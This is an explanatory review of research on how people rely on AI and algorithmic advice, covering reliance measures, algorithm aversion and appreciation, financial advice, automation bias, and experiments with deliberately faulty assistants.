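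The user with 200 yes-or-no questions shows why the first answer matters. Suppose she would have been right on 60% of them alone, that her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Her 200 questions then divide up as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Questions | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | Switches on 30 |
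| Right | Wrong | 30 | Switches on 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer |

Researchers could summarise her behaviour with any of the measures below. The names "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance" come from Schemmer and colleagues. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports accuracy on only the questions where the user and the AI disagreed at first.

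| Measure | How to calculate it | Her result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice, out of all answers | 155/200 = 78% | Whether the advice was right, and whether she already agreed |
| Switching rate | Switches to the advice, out of initial disagreements | 45/90 = 50% | Whether the advice was right |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases where she was wrong and the advice right | 30/60 = 50% | How she handles wrong advice |
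| Relative self-reliance | Right answers she keeps, out of cases where she was right and the advice wrong | 15/30 = 50% | How she handles right advice |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, out of initial disagreements | 45/90 = 50% | Whether she switches too often or too seldom |

When the user and the AI disagree, she switches to its answer half the time, regardless of who is right, so her choices are no better than chance. She rejects a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice only because her first answers disagree with the wrong advice more often. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement for this reason, since nobody can tell whether a user who already agreed was relying on the AI or on herself.

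The excluded cases include the 20 questions on which both were wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach, still common, that counts these as over-reliance. By that count she over-relied on the advice 35 times, although it led her to abandon a right answer only 15 times. A less common approach is to judge whether the technology helped or harmed. In her case, it led her to correct 30 answers and get 15 others wrong, which raised her score from 120 to 135.

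Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each mean little on their own, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Even together, the two scores don't show which strategy is better. The user who scored 50% on both looks more balanced than someone who scored 100% and 0%, but she would have got 15 more answers right by always following the AI.

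An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how easy it is to misread one of these scores. They analysed data from 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But participants also kept their own wrong answers 70.4% of the time when the advice was right, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answer whether or not it was correct.

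Another group saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69.5%. This suggests that participants became modestly better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no such improvement from written explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants correctly overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

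The evidence behind all these measures comes largely from laypeople. Only two of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used people with relevant expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Outside the laboratory, many people consult a chatbot before they have made up their minds, so there is often no first answer to compare with.

### Choices without a right answer

Many of the decisions people bring to a chatbot have no right answer, so nobody can fill in the four cells of the reliance table for them. Somebody can check whether a hotel review was fake, but not whether a parent should have turned down a promotion to spend more time with the children. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have done very little work on how to measure reliance on generative AI, whose answers often can't be marked right or wrong.

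We can instead ask whether the advice matches the user's values, but it may match them in the decision it recommends, the reasons it gives, or both. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. One chatbot recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour, but for reasons that person cared less about. Another gave reasons the person cared about but recommended the opposite decision. For example, it might tell a parent who puts family first that a promotion is worth taking because the money will support the children. The third matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons.

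When participants chose a chatbot to ask for advice, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than the chatbot that shared both their reasons and their decision. That preference weakened when participants imagined using the chatbots for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the chatbots rose from 12% for consulting one to 38% for letting one act on their behalf.

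Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the other option. The results therefore don't show that people like hearing the opposite of what they want. The study also measured which adviser people would choose, but not whether the advice would have served them well.

Some reliance on advice can still be scored despite the objection. A chatbot that advises a parent on the promotion can be wrong about the tax on the higher salary, or recommend a dominated option, such as a job with the same hours and duties as another but lower pay. The parent's reliance on those parts of the advice can be appropriate or inappropriate. But the chatbot's accuracy on tax is no reason to defer to it on how much the evenings at home are worth, because that is a different sort of question.

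## Whether people prefer human or machine advice, and which they follow

People often respond differently to advice depending on whether it comes from a person or a machine, though the source shouldn't matter to someone who knows how accurate the advice is. Researchers have found preferences in both directions. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The best-known experiments on the two can seem to contradict each other.

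### Turning against an algorithm after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the idea of algorithm aversion well known with five studies in 2015. In most of them, participants used application details to predict how well business students would do, and a statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw the model's predictions along with the correct answers. Others saw a person's predictions, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future predictions or to a person's, either their own or another participant's.

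People who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even if they had also watched it beat the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Since the model was better on average, choosing the human meant less accurate predictions. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human. So the studies are evidence that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Later papers often wrongly cite them as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

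A person who knows nothing about a model may assume it is nearly perfect, and can reasonably lose some confidence in it after it makes an error. But switching to a forecaster who makes larger errors is a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists the desire for perfect predictions among the likely causes of algorithm aversion. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

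### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg and colleagues tested whether people rely more on the same advice when they think an algorithm produced it. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. One group read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

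The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the "algorithm" label and 0.30 with the "human" label. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore end up at 152 with the first label and 149 with the second. People's estimates of their chance of being within 10 pounds also rose more after the "algorithm" advice, from 71% to 80%, than after the "human" advice, from 71% to 75%.

The same pattern appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Other researchers in the field, when given a description of the attraction experiment, predicted the opposite result.

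These findings are compatible with the 2015 studies. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and neither did the people in 2015 who saw no predictions and tended to choose the model.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose forecast would determine their bonus. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own forecast than when it was another participant's. A manager who overrules her company's sales software may therefore be overrating her own judgement rather than distrusting software, and might have overruled a colleague too.

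The photograph experiment shows that people can favour algorithmic advice and still rely on it too little. Even when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, people on average moved their estimates less than halfway towards it, although it was only one pound off the correct answer. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

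### Why the task matters

People who are happy for software to check their bank statement for fraud may not want it to be their therapist. Qin and colleagues tried to explain such differences with a meta-analysis of 163 studies, covering more than 82,000 reactions to AI and humans in 93 kinds of decision. Their explanation, as MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes it, is that people favour AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but medical diagnosis often fails the second because patients want a doctor who recognises what is unusual about them.

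The effects are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between people's average reactions to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation of those reactions. A positive number means people preferred AI. The table gives the averages from the meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, excluding eight outliers.

| | AI seems more capable than humans | AI does not seem more capable |
|---|---|---|
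| Personal attention seems unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal attention seems necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

By the usual rules of thumb, these are small to medium effects. Results also vary a lot around the averages. For impersonal tasks at which AI seems better, the researchers expect 80% of new results to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so another study could easily find a slight preference for humans.

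Qin and colleagues also tried sorting the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were. None of these combinations predicted when people would favour AI, which gives some support to the two conditions they settled on. Appreciation of AI was stronger for physical robots than for software. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, perhaps because people there worry less about AI taking their jobs.

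The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022. The explanation may still hold, but people's opinions of what AI can do have probably changed a lot since then. Today's chatbots also ask users about their circumstances, which could make AI seem less impersonal. Some tasks in the bottom row of the table may therefore no longer belong there.

### Judging advice and having to act on it

Some of the studies that Qin and colleagues combined measured behaviour, while others measured only attitudes, and people can think well of advice without being willing to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a later meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice.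 For example, people rated health plans from AI just as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt a plan if a human had recommended it.

The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from the person's own life. Consistent with the finding about bystanders, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found that participants who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones.

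The photograph experiment fits less well, because its participants had to make a decision and still relied more on the algorithm's advice. But guessing a stranger's weight for a small prize is hardly personal, which might explain the result. Investing one's own money should be a better test.

### What investors prefer and what they do

*Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) reports that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions. It would be more useful to know whether that preference affects how they use the advice they receive.

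Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments conducted with Andreas Kappes, one with 138 people and one with 578. Participants rated which adviser they preferred on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average in the smaller experiment was 57, a slight lean towards humans. Participants then played 32 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round they chose how much to invest, saw advice from either an AI or a human, and chose again.

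The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice. The larger experiment, which had 26 rounds, produced the same results. People with a strong preference gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured. But Musso and Kappes found that people's intentions to take an adviser's advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. This makes sense because a preference is a comparison between advisers, and participants had only one adviser in each round.

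*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) describes three experiments with 1,176 people that also showed a gap between preference and behaviour. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and their pay depended on their choices. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in another experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

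Musso found that people gave human and AI advice equal weight, while Merkle found an advantage for AI. This may be because Merkle's two advisers wrote their own recommendations, and ChatGPT's were better or more persuasive. People would then have been responding to the content of the advice rather than its source. Logg and colleagues ruled this out in their own work by giving everyone the same number. Merkle also found that the advantage shrank when participants could see interim results for their investments, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. For example, someone may blame the adviser when a sensible recommendation loses money in a bad month.

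People don't always choose a human over an algorithm. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about the returns and had no strong preference for either the manager or the algorithm.

A preference for human advisers may therefore matter most before people receive any advice. A client who picks the human never sees what the software would have recommended, so she cannot find out that she would have liked it.

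### Liking the advice without acting on it

People can also rate AI advice much more highly than human advice and then make the same decision they would have made without it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

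The AI got far better ratings. Participants found it more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisers found themselves rated, with differences of 0.91 to 0.98 standard deviations. It was also much more talkative, writing 525 words per conversation on average compared with 65 from a human. But the donations hardly differed:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
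|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the advice had no effect. The researchers calculated that the data are about five times as likely if AI and human advice lead to equal donations as if they don't. For AI advice compared with no advice, the figure is only 2.4, which is weak evidence that donations were equal. The gap between those two groups was £4.60, and the results are compatible with AI advice having reduced donations by up to about £10.

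Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had. The donation result was the same when the researchers looked only at those who believed this.

The most likely explanation is that the advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers simply asked the model how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to. Equal donations therefore don't show that people ignored the AI.

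In one experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) likewise found, in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, that a chatbot promoting an investment fund swayed people more than paid human advisers did. Whether advice changes behaviour depends on what the adviser is trying to get people to do, which ratings of its trustworthiness don't measure.

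### How much weight AI advice gets

An employee may now get a forecast from her company's software and then ask her own chatbot for a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) simulated this situation with 69 participants, who played city managers for a university course assignment. In each round, participants forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, and revised it after seeing advice. The advice was labelled as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a "human expert", but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

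They estimated the weights in two ways, and the ranking of the advisers depended on which they used.

| Source of advice | Weight from all rounds pooled | Weight averaged person by person |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The pooled figure is the single weight that best fits all the revisions together. When there is one adviser, it comes to:

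pooled weight = sum of (gap × movement) / sum of (gap²)

Here the gap is the distance from a person's first forecast to the advice, and the movement is how far they then moved towards it. Rounds with large gaps count for much more in the pooled weight. If someone moves 80 units when the gap is 100 and 1 unit when the gap is 10, their weights are 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.45, but their pooled weight is (100 × 80 + 10 × 1) / (100² + 10²), or about 0.79. The higher pooled figures in the table may therefore mean that participants moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast.

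Neither column reliably shows which adviser people trust most. The confidence intervals for the pooled weights largely overlap, at 0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert, and everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks. The overall size of the weights is more informative. The person-by-person averages are close to the 0.43 that Musso found and the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across many experiments, most of them apparently with human advisers.

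When participants saw both AI recommendations together, they still gave 0.35 of the weight to their own first forecast, compared with 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI.

### What surveys of trust can predict

In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed people about using AI to research investments and published the results in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Of 666 investors aged 18 to 40, 56% trusted AI tools for help with investing, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers, according to the law firm Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*.

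A survey like this probably gives a fair idea of where people will look for advice, but is much less useful for predicting how far they will follow it. Most of Merkle's participants would have seemed wary of AI if asked to name their preferred adviser, yet people who received its recommendations followed them more. Opinions can also change quickly with experience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positively about ethical advice from AI once they saw how good it could be.

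Musso's results suggest that answers to "Would you act on this adviser's recommendation about your pension?" would predict behaviour better than answers to "Do you prefer human or AI advisers?", though strong preferences are still worth knowing.

Even a good question about trust does not measure the practical obstacles to getting advice. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants could see the personal AI's advice only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code. With ten characters, they obtained it in only 25%, partly because many people tried and ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds. The later rounds also involved different tasks, so the length of the code may not explain the whole drop, but a small inconvenience can keep people from advice they want.

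People may not know how much they rely on AI, either. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 140,000 messages from chatbot histories donated by 52 people, looking for cases in which they treated the chatbot as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. Participants were often unaware that they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but surveys that ask people about their reliance on AI will miss habits they haven't noticed.

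## Following wrong advice, and being surer of it

People who don't notice how much they rely on AI are unlikely to check its answers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the situation calls for. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot how much tax she owes and pays that sum without looking at the rules may well have this bias. She doesn't have it if she trusts her till to add up prices, because the till is almost never wrong and a mistake would cost her little.

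How much checking a situation calls for depends on the stakes and on how much a check would achieve. Checking is worth the trouble when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose the chatbot's tax figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch four errors in five, and an error would cost £1,000. Checking is then worth £40 on average. The shopkeeper should check if it takes half an hour that she values at £15, but not if it means paying an accountant £200. In the second case, accepting the figure is sensible delegation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

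Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, describing automation bias as a tendency to favour a machine's recommendations over one's own judgement. That would include a driver who prefers a good satnav to her own poor sense of direction. The narrower definition does not count reasonable trust as bias, but it is harder to apply, because a researcher has to know what the user could have expected of the machine as well as what the user did.

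The bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

### Why people might check too little

One explanation is that people accept the advice to save effort. Thinking a problem through is tiring, and they can skip it once an answer is on the screen. If this is the main reason, people should check the advice more when they are rewarded for accuracy.

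People also take fluency as a sign of accuracy. A friend who says "the fourteenth, I think, or maybe the fifteenth" shows that she isn't sure of the date, but a chatbot can state a wrong date as smoothly as a right one. Pearson and colleagues point out that pauses, stumbles and rephrasings help people judge how far to believe each other, and that AI often answers without them.

People may also become surer of themselves because the machine seems certain. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one of their experiments, they randomly selected which of the 300 participants received AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Earlier studies similarly found that searching the internet leads people to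 overrate how well they can explain things.

Adopting an AI's confidence does no harm if its confidence ratings are high only when it is right. In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found that confidence scores improved decisions when they matched the AI's real accuracy. But high confidence ratings can raise users' trust even when the AI is inaccurate, as Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity*.

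These explanations can all be true of the same person, and the main experiments on wrong advice were not designed to separate them.

### Reasoning with a secretly faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample. The problems came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

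In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such problems alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted it | 54% | 53% |
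| Followed it, if they consulted it | 93% | 80% |
| Gave the right final answer | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without the assistant were right 45.8% of the time. Access to the assistant therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when its answer was wrong. The assistant also raised average confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 without it, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't detectably less confident.

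Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, such as by using a calculator for the sums in a budget. They don't consider surrender irrational in itself, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

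Shaw and Nave couldn't observe surrender directly, so they inferred it from what participants did after consulting the assistant and getting a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender and overriding it with the right one as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, participants rejected the assistant's answer but still got the problem wrong.

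The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and participants didn't record an answer before consulting it. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents and then read the same answer from the assistant would count as having surrendered. In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant and followed it on about 42% of the problems where it was wrong, yet accuracy on those problems fell by only 14 points, so many of these people would presumably have made the same mistake alone.

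Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. For each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the odds of surrendering rather than offloading were about 4.4 times as high. The odds were less than half as high for each additional standard deviation of "need for cognition" (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), and lower still for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The result for intelligence may partly reflect skill at these puzzles rather than a general habit of checking, since people who are good at them can more easily see that an answer is wrong.

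In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without the assistant, 33% of their answers were correct, compared with 47% for participants with unlimited time. Hurried participants who used the assistant at least twice answered 71% of problems correctly when its advice was right, which more than made up for the lack of time. When its advice was wrong, they answered only 12% correctly, which is worse than hurried participants did without it.

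In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer, were entered in a $20 lottery, and were told after each problem whether they had been right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. So they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which was responsible.

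### How accurate the assistant has to be

The first experiment's averages can be turned into a break-even point. Let p be the share of the assistant's answers that are right. Access raises a user's accuracy by 25 points in those cases and lowers it by 15 in the rest, so it helps overall when:

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than 15/40, or 37.5% (36% using the unrounded results). In the experiment, the assistant was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still averaged about 51% right, roughly 5 percentage points more than people without it.

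The calculation assumes that people would consult and check a more or less accurate assistant as often as they did this one. That is doubtful. Someone who finds that an assistant is right 95% of the time will probably consult it more and check it less, and so would gain more from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's errors are spread randomly across questions. If they fell mostly on questions that the user could have answered alone, each error would do more damage.

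The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If the errors the assistant causes are three times as harmful as those it prevents, the condition becomes 25 × p > 45 × (1 − p), and the break-even point rises to 64%.

The figure also comes from people who got fewer than half the problems right on their own. In the third experiment, participants without payment or feedback were right 42% of the time on the one problem they answered without the assistant, 69% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong, so their break-even point was 31%. Participants with payment and feedback scored 64%, 81% and 46%, so theirs was about 53%. These figures are rough because each person answered only one problem unaided, but they suggest why an assistant that is right half the time can help people who are guessing and harm people who are trying hard and know what they are doing.

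### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

Shaw and Nave measured whether answers were right, but not whether people should have answered at all. Someone who doesn't know whether two medicines are safe to take together can ask a pharmacist first. A confident answer from a chatbot may lead her to skip that step.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

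In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to ask it. In the last, its answer appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined or answered correctly.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
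|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Experiment 1b repeated Experiment 1a with recorded answers because the live assistant in 1a had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The effect was, if anything, larger.

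People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also more confident. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

In experiment 3, paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. Answering therefore made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Without the AI, they declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong, for an average loss of half a cent per question. With the AI, they lost about 6 cents per question.

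Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that access to the AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In experiment 3, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This conclusion depends on measuring the increases in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose about fourfold with the AI and by less than a third without it, nearly the reverse of what the researchers expected.

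Payment also made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in experiment 3, down from 5.3) and get more answers right when the AI was available. This partly supports the effort explanation, since people could do better when they had a reason to. But most of the effect of the AI remained. Either 10 cents is too little to make people check, or saving effort is only part of the explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer that was already there, or stopped feeling doubt because the answer read so well.

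They also argue that people's reluctance to decline can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This goes too far, because the participants didn't know that the advice was wrong and got no feedback as they went along. When the researchers tried the questions on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car. A participant used to such models therefore had some reason to expect a good answer. Fok and Weld proposed judging users by what they could expect rather than by how things turned out. By that standard, following the AI may have been reasonable for many of these people. The experiments establish that following it harmed them and that they didn't realise this.

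### When people can see for themselves

Most people had little more than a vague memory to help them answer the film questions. Pearson and colleagues, at Lancaster University, used a task in which the evidence was on the screen. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked them to tell which were real. Each face came with a prediction that was right half the time and was said to come from either an algorithm or 100 human experts.

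People who thought the guidance came from an algorithm agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Those who thought it came from a human agreed on 30.2 and 16.7, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two sources. Overall, participants classified 66% of the faces correctly, about the same as the 67% that people achieved without guidance in an earlier study.

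People can agree with a prediction without being influenced by it. Someone who is right 67% of the time alone would agree with about 27 of the 40 right predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones without reading any of them. On that rough comparison, the guidance changed people's answers on about four or five faces in each set of 40. These participants were much more cautious with bad advice than those in the film experiments, perhaps because they could look at the face and judge for themselves. The guidance was also a single formulaic sentence, which is less persuasive than a chatbot's explanation.

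Their confidence was also better founded. In both groups, people were right more often when they felt surer. They were less aware of how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on only 50 of the 80 faces.

Lancaster University's press release, *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, emphasises a different result. Among people who received AI guidance, those with a more favourable attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. The researchers did not find this among people who received human guidance. That fits Shaw and Nave's finding about trust. But finding a relationship in one group and not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, and in the study's main comparison, AI guidance did no more harm than the same guidance from humans.

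### Advice that makes people less sure

AI advice doesn't always raise confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate labelled "AI", which the researchers had set above or below their own prediction, and made a final prediction.

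Participants were less confident after seeing the advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected it. Someone could therefore keep her answer but become less sure of it. This may be reasonable, because a second opinion that contradicts yours is some evidence that you are wrong. It would be a mistake only if she knew the adviser was worthless, and in this experiment only the researchers knew that. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop might have come from people simply reconsidering their predictions.

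The result is easier to reconcile with the other experiments if the effect of advice on confidence depends on what the user had in mind beforehand. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to a number, and the advice always disagreed with it. In the film experiments, many people had no answer of their own for the AI to contradict. Logg and colleagues' participants did commit to an answer first, and their confidence rose after advice, but that advice was not designed to conflict with their guesses.

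People also differed in how well they knew when to stick with their own judgement. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

### What engineered errors show about accurate advisers

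In all these experiments, the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good chatbot would. If an assistant were right 98% of the time, only about one participant in eight would see any errors in seven questions, and a study of errors would need thousands of people. Because the researchers chose the error rate, the experiments can estimate how much harm a wrong answer does but not how often people get one.

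When advisers are accurate, the more common problem may be that people follow them too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research in which people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when their advisers were the most accurate. In the experiments in the Journal of Management Studies' *The confidence equation*, people who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested advisers of different quality on the same task, spotting lies in game show transcripts. A high-quality AI adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew how good it was. A low-quality one made people do worse than they could alone, but only when they didn't know how bad it was.

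So the objection is right about overall harm. Marcoccia and colleagues' results are not evidence that access to a chatbot cuts people's accuracy to a third in ordinary use. The objection is less convincing about the occasions when a good adviser fails. People tend to check a machine less as they come to trust it, so each error from a reliable assistant could do more damage than an error from a poor one. Marcoccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when advice is usually right.

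Colombatto and colleagues studied event planning, which is closer to everyday use. GPT-4 wrote plans that were sensible on the whole, and the researchers removed one important step from each. Participants who chose to get the advice, or who relied on it more, wrote more detailed plans of their own but tended to leave out the same step. An omission like this is probably harder to notice than a wrong answer, because nothing on the screen looks false.

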